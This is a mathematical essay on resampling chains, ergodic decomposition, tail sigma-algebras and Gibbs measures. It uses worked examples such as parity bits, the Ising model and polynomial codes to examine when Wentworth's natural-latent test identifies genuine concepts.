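*Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes the label as a minimal sufficient statistic for the long-run distribution. This means that the label determines how the chain behaves in the long run, and no coarser summary does. The label may leave out information that helps to predict the next few steps. In the gear, for example, the vibrations of neighbouring patches help to predict the next patch we redraw, even though their current values eventually stop affecting the chain.

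The rules for redrawing determine the ergodic distributions but not their weights. If the two variables are a coin flip and a perfect record of it, each is redrawn by copying the other, whether the coin is fair or lands heads nine times in ten. The conserved event is the same, but the conserved information is one bit for the fair coin and about 0.47 bits for the biased one. Two observers who agree on every conditional distribution of one variable given the rest will therefore find the same ergodic distributions but may disagree about their weights.

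Berti and colleagues prove that two variables with a joint density can't have a continuum of components, although an infinite state space can in general. Suppose X and Y are real numbers with a joint density on the plane. Any conserved quantity must satisfy h(X) = k(Y) with probability one. For each value x, this restricts Y to the set where k(y) = h(x), and that set must have positive length, because otherwise the density would give it no probability. But k can be constant on sets of positive length for at most countably many values, so the conserved quantity is discrete. It could identify which of several regions contains the pair (X, Y), for example, but it can't be a length that varies continuously.

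### The graph of possible states

We can find the components of a finite system without simulating anything. Draw a dot for each state in the support and join two dots if the states differ in exactly one variable. If x and x′ differ only in variable i, then redrawing that variable takes the chain from x to x′ with probability

P(x′) / P(x₋ᵢ),

which is positive because x′ is in the support. The chain can therefore cross every line in both directions, and it can make no other moves except to stay where it is. The ergodic components are the connected pieces of this graph.

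The graph depends on which states are possible and not on how probable they are. If every combination of values is possible, we can get from any state to any other by changing one variable at a time, so the graph has one component and the chain conserves nothing. Wentworth had to move to infinite systems to avoid this result for finite ones.

The discussion under *Natural latents the math*, a post about the same theory, describes probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents, the variables that are both mediators and redundant. A strongly redundant variable is also weakly redundant, so it is a function of the component label. If no combination has probability zero, the graph has a single component, which makes the label and every exact natural latent constant. A constant is a mediator only if the variables are independent.

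An example from Berti and colleagues shows how sensitive the components are to the support. A point (X, Y) is drawn at random from the lower left and upper right quarters of a square. Both coordinates are below one half in the lower left quarter and above one half in the upper right, so redrawing one coordinate can't take the chain from one quarter to the other. The chain therefore stays in the quarter where it started. If the upper quarter is extended to the left by a thin strip, some values of X occur in both regions, and when the chain reaches one of them, redrawing Y can take it across. However thin the strip, the influence of the chain's starting point eventually fades. No finite sample could rule out a sufficiently thin strip, so samples alone can't confirm exact conservation.

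Two regions with empty space between them can belong to the same component. If one lies directly above the other, they share values of X, and redrawing Y can move the chain between them in a single step. The components depend on which regions share values of all but one variable, so they may look quite different from the shapes in a picture.

### Two tables with the same label

The component label is always redundant in the weak sense, but it may fail to be a mediator. The smallest examples that show the difference clearly have two variables, X₁ and X₂, each with the values 1 to 4. In the first example, rows give the value of X₁ and columns the value of X₂:

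| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The possible states form two 2×2 blocks with total probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Redrawing X₁ moves the state up or down its column, and redrawing X₂ moves it along its row. Neither move can leave the block, and together they can reach every cell in it, so the two blocks are the components. The label K says which block the state is in. Its entropy is

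H(K) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

The second example changes only the four entries in the first block:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second table has the same support, and its first block still has probability 0.6, so the chain again conserves K and the same 0.971 bits. But K is a mediator only in the first table, where learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂ once we know the block. In the second table, if we know only that the state is in the first block, X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If we also learn that X₁ = 1, the probability that X₂ = 1 rises to 0.25/0.30, or five sixths.

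The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ can include information that the label leaves out. It is 0.971 bits in the first table, all due to the label, and about 1.181 bits in the second. The extra 0.210 bits come from the tendency of X₁ and X₂ to match inside the first block. X₂ differs from X₁ one time in six there, so the chain gradually destroys this information, leaving only information about which block the chain is in.

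Redrawing both variables at once has a different effect. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell use one such step to construct a candidate natural latent. They draw each new value given the old values of all the other variables, and reason that if a natural latent exists, this step keeps it and replaces the remaining noise. In the first table one step is enough, and the new pair shares exactly 0.971 bits with the old pair. In the second table the new pair still shares about 1.35 bits with the old pair, because each new value partly copies an old value. Only repeated resampling reduces this to the 0.971 bits in the label.

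Wentworth and Lorell show that two variables have an exact natural latent only when a deterministic constraint accounts for all the dependence between them, and that the constraint's value is then the latent. In both tables, the two variables always agree about the block, and this is the most informative constraint they satisfy. The block label is therefore a natural latent in the first table. The second table has no natural latent, because any variable that both X₁ and X₂ determine is a function of the label and so can't explain why they tend to match inside the first block. Resampling one variable at a time finds the same label in both tables because it tests only for redundancy. We have to check separately whether the label is also a mediator, which depends on the probabilities inside each component.

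## Tail sigma-algebras and the infinite limit

When every combination of values is possible, a resampling chain on finitely many variables conserves nothing. But in Wentworth's stick example, the chain conserves the stick's length if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of steps does. Tail sigma-algebras make this precise by starting with infinitely many variables. They contain the events that the remaining variables still determine after we discard any finite set of variables.

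### Tails in time and tails in space

Probability theorists use "tail" in two senses, both different from "invariant". An invariant event depends on the present state, and no step of the chain changes whether it is true. A tail event of the chain's trajectory is one we could determine by watching the chain from any time onwards, however late. If successive states are independent, every such event has probability zero or one, by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. *A Zero-One Law for Markov Chains* (2020) points out that this can fail for a Markov chain, whose states are not independent.

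For example, a knight moving at random around a chessboard changes the colour of its square with every move, so anyone who sees where it stands after a million moves knows the colour it started on. "The knight started on white" is therefore a tail event of the trajectory. But "the knight is on white" is not invariant, because each move reverses it. Every invariant event has probability 0 or 1, because a knight can reach every square. A proof in *Convergence of spherical averages for actions of Fuchsian Groups* (2018) relies on the same pattern, that if a trajectory's tail splits into several indivisible events, moving the clock forward one step permutes them.

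Random-order resampling has no such alternation, so its trajectory's tail contains only invariant events. To see why, let F be a bounded quantity that we can work out from the trajectory however late we start watching, and let fₜ be the forecast of F given X(t). Then f₀ = Tᵗfₜ for every t. Let h be any function of the state whose average given the invariant events is zero. By the symmetry of T,

E[f₀h] = E[fₜ · Tᵗh],

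and the right-hand side goes to zero because Tᵗh does. So f₀ depends only on invariant events. The same is true of every later forecast, and the forecasts converge to F itself. The argument fails for the knight because Tᵗh need not go to zero. If h is 1 on white squares and −1 on black ones, each move only reverses its sign.

The tail sigma-algebra of the variables has nothing to do with time. Write σ(X outside Λ) for the events that the variables outside a set Λ settle. The tail sigma-algebra is

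𝓣 = ⋂ σ(X outside Λ), over all finite sets Λ.

The tail sigma-algebra 𝓣 contains the events that we can discard any finite number of variables and still determine from the rest. For an infinite sequence of coin flips, it contains "the long-run proportion of heads is above 0.6" but not "the first flip is heads". Georgii, Häggström and Maes call tail events macroscopic and events about a finite region microscopic in *The random geometry of equilibrium phases*. With only finitely many variables, we could discard them all, so 𝓣 would contain only the certain event and the impossible one.

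Tail information doesn't have to spread in every direction. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth considered a house with a directional antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons*, and agreed that layers drawn along the beam carry different information from layers drawn elsewhere. If the beam went on forever, the episode would be tail information, because no finite region of air would contain every copy of it. Some tail information doesn't travel in any single direction. The entry *Tail triviality* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics cites sequences, infinite to the left and to the right, in which neither end alone determines the outcome of any uncertain event, but the two ends together do. Layers moving outwards in only one direction would not capture this information.

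### Redrawing finite blocks

Suppose we can redraw any finite block of variables at once from its distribution given everything outside it. *Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (Le Ny, 2007) shows that the events this never changes are exactly the tail events, up to probability zero. A tail event doesn't depend on the variables in the block, so redrawing them can't change it. Conversely, if redrawing a block never changes an event, the variables outside the block determine that event. If this holds for every finite block, the event is a tail event.

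Here we can add the events of probability zero before or after taking the intersection and get the same result, unlike in the example of the coin and its perfect record. This works because we can use a sequence of blocks Λₙ that grow to include every variable. Suppose that for each n, the event A differs only with probability zero from some event Aₙ about the variables outside Λₙ. Then "infinitely many of the Aₙ happen" is a tail event that also differs from A only with probability zero.

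Redrawing one variable at a time may conserve more than the tail events. For example, if every variable has an exact twin, single redraws change nothing. But if each variable has finitely many values, and every combination of values in any finite block has positive probability given the variables outside it, single redraws conserve only the tail events. With the outside variables fixed, we can then get from any combination in the block to any other by changing one variable at a time. An event that no single redraw can change is therefore true for all of these combinations or for none, so it depends only on the variables outside the block. Sergeant-Perthuis (2024), in *Characterization of extreme Gibbs measures for a Categorical Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, makes a similar positivity assumption to extend part of the theory to systems whose complete state nobody can know at once.

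A chain can't pick uniformly from infinitely many variables. The usual solution is to give each variable its own clock, which rings at random times, once per unit of time on average, and to redraw the variable whenever its clock rings. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) describes this method under the name Glauber dynamics. Infinitely many clocks ring in any interval, however short. When the interactions have a short range and the positivity condition holds, this chain still conserves exactly the tail events.

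However, the tail sigma-algebra of the whole universe contains no information about any particular gear. A gear has finitely many atoms, so a single block can include all of them, and redrawing that block loses the gear's speed. We can apply the idea to a gear only by treating the gear itself as infinite. Georgii and colleagues defend the same idealization in physics. They write that every system in nature is finite, but that exact results about bulk quantities require an infinite system, which approximates a very large finite one.

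### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, is uniformly distributed between zero and one, and someone flips the coin infinitely many times. By the law of large numbers, the long-run proportion of heads is θ. Changing finitely many flips doesn't affect this proportion, so θ is tail information. It is also the only tail information, because the flips are independent given θ. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, every tail event then has probability zero or one given θ, so θ almost surely determines whether the event occurs.

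De Finetti's theorem says that if the probability of any list of heads and tails doesn't depend on its order, an infinite sequence of flips is a mixture of sequences from coins with fixed biases, so we don't have to assume that a bias exists. Ensarguet and Perrone present this as another ergodic decomposition, for a process that permutes the flips instead of redrawing them. The fixed-bias coins are again the ergodic components.

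The bias is a mediator between the flips. With infinitely many flips it is also exactly redundant, because the odd-numbered flips alone determine it and so do the even-numbered ones. It is therefore an exact natural latent over these two halves, with a continuous range of values. Berti and colleagues ruled out a continuous conserved quantity for two real variables with a joint density. Their result doesn't apply here because the two halves always have the same long-run frequency, so their joint distribution has no density relative to the product of their marginal distributions.

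With n flips, the chain eventually forgets the bias. If the other n − 1 flips contain h heads, a redrawn flip is heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 1). Averaging over which flip we redraw, one step reduces the expected gap between the number of heads and n/2 by the fraction

2 / (n(n + 1)).

A sweep of n redraws therefore closes about 2/n of the gap. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* analyses a similar chain, which redraws the bias given the flips and then all n flips given the bias. Each round closes exactly 2/(n + 2) of the gap, and the number of rounds needed for the influence of the starting state to fade is proportional to n.

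Suppose 100 coin flips all start as heads. After 50 rounds, the expected number of heads is still about 69, and at least one event has a probability that differs from its long-run value by at least 0.18. After 200 rounds, the expected number is 51, and no event's probability differs from its long-run value by more than about 0.02.

The fraction of the gap that remains after T rounds is (1 − 2/(n + 2))ᵀ. If n goes to infinity while T stays fixed, this approaches one and the chain retains all its information about the bias. If T goes to infinity while n stays fixed, it approaches zero. If both grow with T = cn, it approaches e^(−2c), so one round per flip leaves about 14% of the gap. The finite chain doesn't determine which of these limits to take.

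Wentworth's stick works the same way. He assumed a flat prior, which spreads equally over an infinite range of lengths and so isn't really a probability distribution, and this is why his length could wander arbitrarily far. Suppose instead that the prior for the length is normal with standard deviation τ, and that each of the N measurements has an error of standard deviation σ. Each round then keeps the fraction

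τ² / (τ² + σ²/N)

of the expected gap between the length and its prior mean. If τ is 10 mm, σ is 1 mm and there are 10,000 measurements, a round loses about one part in a million. The same formula gives the coin's rate, because the variance of the bias is 1/12 and the average variance of a single flip is 1/6.

With infinitely many measurements, their average is exactly the length of the stick, and redrawing finitely many of them doesn't change it. The tail sigma-algebra makes precise the order of limits that Wentworth wanted. But resampling is hypothetical, so nothing about a real stick determines how many rounds we should imagine. The infinite limit is a good guide only if we imagine far fewer rounds than there are measurements.

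### Infinite information in one number

Lang worried that the information surviving in an infinite system might itself be infinite. It is infinite for the coin, because n flips give roughly ½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits of information about the bias, which grows without limit (2.7 bits for 100 flips, 6.0 bits for 10,000). But all this information is about a single number, so infinite entropy alone is no reason to think that a summary is unmanageable.

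The number of continuous quantities isn't a reliable measure of size either, because we can combine the digits of many numbers into one, and a sigma-algebra doesn't distinguish that one number from the many it encodes. The rate at which the conserved information emerges as we observe more variables is more informative. With k separate parameters, the amount of this information in n observed variables typically grows like (k/2) log₂ n.

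*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) uses growth of this kind to study text. It calls a source strongly nonergodic if fully describing what stays constant in its output takes an infinite sequence of independent random bits, or "facts". Even the coin meets this definition, because the binary digits of a uniformly distributed bias are independent fair bits. But each further digit takes about four times as many flips to learn as the one before. In a perigraphic process, the number of facts that a text reveals grows like a power of its length, so the conserved information is more like an encyclopedia than a single measurement.

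The tail may also distinguish between many disordered "glassy" states. *A-localized states for clock models on trees and their extremal decomposition* (2024) studies such a case on infinite branching trees, using clock models, in which each variable points to one of several positions around a circle. So Lang's question about the size of F has to be answered separately for each system.

### Gibbs measures and the Ising model

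In the late 1960s, Roland Dobrushin and, separately, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle defined probability distributions for infinite systems by specifying the conditional distribution of every finite block given the variables outside it. A distribution with these conditional distributions is called a Gibbs measure. Sometimes several distributions satisfy the same specification, which physicists call a phase transition.

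Their standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, from the 1920s. In two dimensions, each point of an infinite square grid has a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down). If the four neighbouring spins add up to s, a redrawn spin is up with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2βs)),

where β is high when the temperature is low. The critical value is β = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.44. At higher temperatures, which means smaller β, only one distribution obeys the rule. At lower temperatures there are two, one mostly up and one mostly down, together with every mixture of them. For example, at β = 0.5 the average spin is 0.91 in the upward phase, which means that about 96% of the spins point up.

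Suppose the system is equally likely to be in either phase. The average spin over the whole grid is then either 0.91 or −0.91, and it is tail information because no finite block affects it. The two phases have no other tail information, so the chain conserves exactly one bit, the sign of the average spin. At or above the critical temperature, the chain conserves no information.

The bit survives even though every redraw is noisy. At β = 0.5, a spin whose four neighbours all point up is still redrawn as down 1.8% of the time. A 10% error rate was enough to erase everything about the coin and its record, but each spin in the grid has four neighbours, which are part of a larger ordered region and tend to correct its errors. If the spins are arranged along a line, each has only two neighbours, and no bit survives at any temperature above zero.

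A Gibbs measure is extremal if it isn't a mixture of two different Gibbs measures for the same rules. The extremal measures are exactly those in which every tail event has probability zero or one, and Peled gives a short proof in *Topics in Statistical Physics and Probability Theory*. Suppose a tail event A has some other probability. The variables outside any finite block determine whether A happens, so learning that A happened doesn't change the rules for the block. The distributions given A and given "not A" are therefore both Gibbs measures, and the original is a mixture of the two.

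Conversely, Peled shows that two different Gibbs measures for the same rules must assign different probabilities to some tail event. For example, one extremal measure may give the event probability zero and another may give it probability one. Any mixture of the two then gives it a probability strictly between zero and one.

Le Ny also describes how to find the component from a single configuration. We fix the spins outside a large box, use the conditional rules to calculate the distribution inside, and let the box grow. With probability one, this distribution converges to an extremal Gibbs measure. We can use this limit as Wentworth's F. Calculating it requires only the configuration and the conditional rules, not prior weights for the phases.

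### Independence at a distance

Tail sigma-algebras, with a standard convergence theorem, also give a sound proof of a version of Wentworth's second theorem. That theorem said that distant layers are independent given what resampling conserves. His proof relied on a factorization that can fail, as the example of the six hat wearers showed.

Let B be a finite group of variables, each with finitely many values, and let Λ₁, Λ₂, … be finite blocks that grow to include every variable. As m increases, the forecast of B given everything outside Λₘ converges to the forecast given only the tail information. Lévy's downward theorem guarantees this. It follows that

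I(B; X outside Λₘ | 𝓣) = H(B | 𝓣) − H(B | X outside Λₘ) → 0.

Any finite block overlaps only finitely many of Wentworth's non-overlapping layers, so sufficiently distant layers lie outside it and therefore become independent of B given 𝓣. The proof doesn't use a graph or require neighbouring layers to share any quantity exactly. In the string example, no two generations have quite the same average length, but the limit of those averages is tail information.

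When single redraws conserve only the tail events, this is Wentworth's theorem with 𝓣 as F. It still does not determine whether F is small, and it concerns only the limit, so it guarantees nothing about layers at any particular distance.

### One world, one component

A real magnet below its critical temperature points one way. Georgii and colleagues note that any configuration typical of a mixture is typical of one of its extremal components. They conclude that extremal measures describe what we can see in nature, while a mixture describes a system whose exact state we don't know.

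There is a serious objection to using invariant events as a test for concepts. If the probabilities describe only the component that the actual world is in, every invariant event has probability zero or one, and the test finds no concepts. In the upward phase, for example, "the magnetization is up" has probability one, so the chain conserves zero bits. The same is true of a coin whose actual bias is 0.3. The direction of the magnetization counts as a concept only under a prior that gives both directions positive probability.

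One reply is that a concept is supposed to distinguish between possible worlds. An agent that meets unfamiliar magnets needs some way to represent how they differ, even though each magnet has only one direction. Wentworth gave a similar account of probability in the AXRP interview when asked how a deterministic universe could contain uncertainty. He answered that measurements have limited precision, so many states of the world produce the same observation. In billiards, each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's path, so a nanometre's difference at the start soon matters.

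This accepts that the test depends on a prior. Someone has to decide which worlds are possible, but as long as each phase has a positive probability, the exact weights change only the number of bits, as with the biased coin and its record.

For the magnet, the conditional rules can do this. An observer who has only seen the upward phase can estimate β from how often spins disagree with their neighbours. The rule is symmetric between up and down, so the observer can infer that a downward phase is possible without having seen one. The prior then only has to assign a probability to each phase. This seems to be the best answer to the objection, because it derives the alternatives from regularities visible within a single component.

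It doesn't work for the coin. Someone who sees only the flips of a coin with bias 0.3 will learn that each flip is heads with probability 0.3 whatever the other flips are, and only one distribution obeys that rule. Under the rule that allows every bias, each flip depends on the long-run frequency of the others, which never varies within one sequence. To learn that bias can vary, the observer has to see many coins or start with a prior that allows for it. The gear is closer to the magnet, since each patch of metal has to move with its neighbours and this local rule is compatible with many speeds. Pencils are probably closer to the coin, because the rules governing one pencil's atoms don't show which other kinds of pencil are likely to exist.

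## Reducible chains that conserve the wrong information

The chains for the coin and the magnet conserved sensible information, namely how the coin fell and which way the magnet points. But a resampling chain can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with concepts. A chain is reducible if it can't reach every possible state from every other. Statisticians consider reducibility a fault, but in a finite system it is the only source of Wentworth's abstract information.

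### Stuck samplers

A reducible chain samples only the component it started in, and its output may not show that others exist. *Estimating genealogies from linked marker data*, for example, describes a sampler for family trees and for the paths by which alleles, the variants of a gene, passed down them. Changing one allele at a time can't reach every history that fits the data, and giving someone different ancestors usually means changing several paths at once. The sampler therefore resamples the parents and allele paths of a group of individuals together, while keeping everyone else's paths fixed.

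The facts that the small steps couldn't change were by-products of the step size, so nobody would call them natural concepts. But the same objection applies to the coin and its perfect record, because a chain that redraws both at once doesn't conserve the result. What a chain conserves depends on its moves as well as on the distribution. It also depends on the coordinates. *Connectedness conditions for the convergence of the Gibbs sampler* (Hobert, Robert and Goutis, 1997) shows that the sampler can converge under every smooth change of variables only if the support is connected. A test for concepts therefore needs a way to tell facts about the world from artifacts of the sampler.

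### Three bits with an even sum

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The possible states are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability one quarter, so the sum is always even. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses this example to show that three variables can depend on one another even when every pair is independent.

Suppose the state is 101 and we discard the last bit. The remaining bits are 1 and 0, so the missing bit must be 1, and we draw the same value again. This happens whichever bit we discard, because any two possible states differ in two bits and a redraw changes at most one. The chain therefore never moves. Each state is its own component, and the chain conserves both bits of information in the starting state.

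Some computer storage deliberately works this way, with two disks holding data and a third holding their parity, so that any one disk can fail without loss. The scheme protects whatever is on the disks, including random noise. Likewise, the chain preserves the entire state of the three bits without summarizing it.

Checking whether the label is a mediator doesn't help, because here the label is the whole state, and a complete record of the variables is always a mediator.

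The chain even conserves more information than the variables share. Total correlation, a standard measure of overall dependence, is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, or 3 − 2 = 1 bit here. With two variables, the conserved information can't exceed the total correlation, because anything that each variable determines on its own is part of their mutual information. With three or more variables, it can. For n bits with an even sum, the total correlation is one bit, but the chain conserves n − 1 bits.

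Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the term synergy for information that a combination of variables provides but its members don't provide alone. Neither X₁ nor X₂ alone gives any information about X₃, but together they determine it, so there is one bit of synergy and no redundancy. The chain conserves this bit anyway. Each redraw uses all the other variables together, so it doesn't matter whether one of them determines the missing value or only the combination does.

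The O-information compares the two kinds of dependence. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) gives the formula

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For three identical copies of a fair bit, Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1. For the three bits with an even sum, Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. The chain conserves one bit for the copies and two for the even-sum bits, so it gives the higher score to the system with no redundancy between single variables.

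Synergy is common. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds that in binary systems with randomly drawn joint probabilities, O-information falls on average without limit as the number of variables grows. Most large systems of this kind are synergistic, so the average isn't due to a few extreme cases. But a distribution drawn this way almost surely gives every combination a positive probability, so a resampling chain conserves nothing. The chain conserves synergistic information indefinitely, as if it were redundant, only when the synergy is exact, as in the parity example.

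### Three groupings, three concepts

Now treat X₁ and X₂ as a single variable, and alternately redraw this pair and X₃. If X₃ is 0, the redrawn pair is 00 or 11 with equal probability. If X₃ is 1, the pair is 01 or 10. The pair always determines X₃, so X₃ never changes. The first redraw of the pair erases all other information about the starting state, so the chain now conserves one bit, the value of X₃.

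The three bits can be split into a pair and a single bit in three ways, and each split conserves a different bit as its "concept". Suppose Alice pairs X₁ with X₂, and Bob pairs X₂ with X₃. They agree on every probability, but Alice's concept is X₃ and Bob's is X₁. These two concepts are independent, as are any two of the three bits.

Each concept is an exact natural latent for its own grouping. In Alice's grouping, each part determines X₃, and the parts are independent given X₃. The guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell proved still holds, because it assumes that both agents divide the observables in the same way, but this example shows how much the guarantee depends on that assumption.

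The ambiguity grows quickly. We can split ten bits with an even sum into two groups in 511 ways. Each split conserves the parity that its two groups share, and the 511 parities are all different and pairwise independent. By contrast, if we cut a gear into two large pieces, both move at the gear's speed wherever we cut. This suggests that we can separate the cases by trusting a conserved fact only if it survives most changes of grouping.

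### Weak and strong redundancy

Strong redundancy is the strictest version of this requirement, since each variable must determine the fact on its own. It rules out the parity example because X₁ and X₂ are independent and so can't both determine the same uncertain event.

But strong redundancy can also discard good information. Let X₁ and X₂ be identical copies of a fair coin flip, and let X₃ be an unrelated flip. Resampling one variable at a time conserves the copied flip and loses the unrelated one, which seems to be the right answer. The copied flip isn't strongly redundant, however, because X₃ says nothing about it. The three small systems compare as follows, in bits:

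| | Three copies | Three bits with an even sum | Two copies and an unrelated bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| O-information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conserved by single redraws (weakly redundant) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strongly redundant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strict condition fails to detect a fact that two variables record perfectly if the list also includes even one irrelevant variable. For example, the colour of a bicycle is strongly redundant over patches of the bicycle, but not over patches of a photograph that also shows the sky. To apply the condition, we must already know which patches belong to the bicycle, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

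Strong redundancy also loses facts about frequencies, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth's example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a mutation that about 10% of human genomes carry. A single genome shows only whether one person has the mutation, so estimating how common it is requires many genomes.

Other conditions lie between these two, and Williams and Beer arrange them all in a lattice. Each entry lists groups of variables, each of which must supply the information. For three variables, weak redundancy corresponds to {12}{13}{23}, Alice's grouping to {12}{3}, and strong redundancy to {1}{2}{3}. Any fact that satisfies a stricter condition in this sequence also satisfies the looser ones. Grouping variables can therefore remove facts from the set that single redraws conserve, but never add any.

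### Redrawing larger blocks

To fix this, Wentworth suggested in his exchange with the reviewers that the process could redraw small sets of variables at once. Two variables that are tightly coupled to each other and independent of everything else could then no longer keep each other's values fixed.

More generally, suppose we can redraw any k of n variables together. By the earlier argument about averages of projections, the chain conserves exactly the events that every set of n − k variables determines. With k = 1 this is weak redundancy, and with k = n − 1 it is strong redundancy. Redrawing pairs is enough to eliminate the parity example for any number of bits above two, because changing two bits at a time can reach every state with an even sum.

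But the chain then loses every fact whose only copies fit inside one block. Redrawing pairs loses the copied coin flip in the table, and redrawing blocks of a hundred loses anything that only a hundred variables record. Someone has to choose k, and the distribution doesn't determine how many copies a concept should need.

Samplers are similarly sensitive to the choice of blocks. Mak and Hobert (2026), in *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers*, study when forecasts approach their limits at a geometric rate. If redrawing one variable at a time achieves this, so does every blocked version, but one way of blocking can achieve it when another doesn't. They treat a block redraw as a projection onto the functions that ignore the whole block. When some states are impossible, we can't find these functions by checking the variables separately. For example, with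 three bits whose sum is even, we can compute any function of the state without using X₁, or without using X₂, but if we use neither, we can compute only functions of X₃.

Larger blocks don't eliminate synergy in general, either. The error-correcting polynomials used in QR codes provide a counterexample. Suppose each of 10,000 variables records the value of the same random polynomial at a different nonzero point. The polynomial has 200 coefficients in a finite field of 16,384 elements, so each value takes 14 bits. Any 200 of the variables are independent, but together they determine the polynomial and therefore all the other values. If we redraw 9,800 variables at once given the other 200, they all come back unchanged. The chain therefore conserves the whole state, which contains 2,800 bits.

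### Recognizing a dog

Everyday concepts often involve synergy. In a discussion of natural latents, one commenter asked how one could use the theory to find the concept of a dog in a description of individual atoms. Suppose a cube containing a dog is divided into tiny cells, each recording the atoms inside it. Knowing that the cube contains a dog gives a lot of information about the whole cube but almost none about any one cell, because the same atoms could belong to a cat or an elephant. A cell containing a fragment of DNA is an exception. Requiring strong redundancy over the cells would therefore exclude the concept of a dog.

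One of the theory's developers agreed that strong redundancy is too strict here, but said weak redundancy is too lax, since we can lose far more than one atom and still recognize the dog. The developer hoped for a condition in between, such as recognizing the dog from most random samples of 2% of the atoms. But a code can hide information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. The developer thought such a code required variables with exponentially large entropy, and that a reasonable limit on their size might exclude it.

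That hope looks too optimistic. In the polynomial example, suppose the hidden information is the constant term. Any 200 variables, or 2% of the total, reveal it, while any 199 leave every value equally likely. Each variable needs only 14 bits, and a patch of a hundred atoms can hold far more. Such codes would have to be excluded for some other reason, perhaps that they rarely occur in matter nobody has engineered.

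The developer's word "most" also causes a problem for an exact test. Some samples of a dog's atoms contain only water. If the chain redraws random blocks, it will eventually keep only such a sample, and the information that this was a dog can then be lost. A fact is conserved exactly only if every sample is sufficient to reveal it. If only most samples reveal it, it can at best fade slowly.

Dividing the world into a few large chunks works better for the dog. Half of a dog is usually recognizable, and synergy among atoms inside a chunk is harmless because only the chunks have to agree. Three chunks are safer than two. If we divide bits with an even sum into three groups, any two groups are independent, so nothing is strongly redundant and the spurious concepts disappear. With two groups, one spurious concept always remains.

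Chunking can also lose information. If both copies of a fact fall in the same chunk, it can't be confirmed from the other chunks. This matters little for facts with many copies, since ten copies assigned at random to two chunks all land together only about 0.2% of the time. It matters more for concepts that apply to a whole but to none of its large parts. The commenter's example was a nanomachine in which the position of one appendage is compatible with both gathering resources and travelling, so it may not be possible to tell from any one part what the machine is doing. The same is true of numbers. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but none of them alone contains any information about "three", and removing one changes the count.

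The commenter also considered using moments in time as the variables, so that each frame of a video shows the whole dog. This conserves the fact that it is a dog, which stays true in the next frame, but not the nanomachine's current activity if the machine switches tasks between frames. More broadly, the commenter found the solution unsatisfying because many abstractions seem to be about robust synergy.

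## What the invariant sigma-algebra leaves undetermined

The invariant sigma-algebra doesn't determine the choice of variables, and this is the most serious gap. Whether resampling finds a dog depends on whether the variables are atoms, large chunks or moments in time. The sigma-algebra also leaves open what the chain does in cases of probability zero, what to call the components, and how to schedule the redraws. These other choices are mostly harmless, except for the size of the blocks we redraw.

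### The division into variables

Suppose the state consists of two identical fair bits, so it is 00 or 11 with equal probability. Each bit determines the other, so the chain conserves one bit of information. We can also describe the same state by the first bit and whether the two bits differ. The second variable is always "no", so it gives no information about the first. Resampling the first bit is then a fair coin flip, and the chain conserves nothing. We can translate either description into the other without loss, but the test finds a concept only in the first.

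*Natural Abstractions* gives a physical version, with two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Physicists describe such a pair either by the two positions or by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The sign is redundant in the first description but not in the second. The two opposite quarters of the square used by Berti and colleagues show why. Changing one coordinate at a time never moves a point from one quarter to the other, but changing the centre of mass while keeping the distance fixed moves it along a diagonal, which can pass through both.

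Without some restriction on the variables, any concept we can define as a function of the complete state can pass the test. Let S be the complete state and K any function of it, and suppose we describe the world by the pair (K, S). Redrawing K given S returns the same K, and redrawing S given K gives a random state with the same K, so the chain conserves K and nothing else. K is also a mediator, because the first variable is K itself, which is constant once we know K. K is therefore an exact natural latent. For example, if we describe a die by the number it shows and whether that number is prime, the test returns "prime" as the concept.

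Wentworth takes the restriction from the local structure of physics, so the variables should describe patches of space and time. He argued that it makes no sense to mix the states of five patches that are far apart, and that an agent's senses won't mix them either. We can still describe the inside of each patch as we like, but this freedom is harmless because replacing Xᵢ with a one-to-one function of itself leaves every σ(X₋ᵢ) and their intersection unchanged. A physicist in the same discussion said that researchers trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have a similar problem and take a similar approach. They want a definition that no operation inside a single patch can affect, though operations that mix patches may.

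One reviewer remained sceptical because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seems reasonable, even though the centre of mass isn't local. The reviewer also pointed out that a series of local changes of variables can combine into one that involves many variables.

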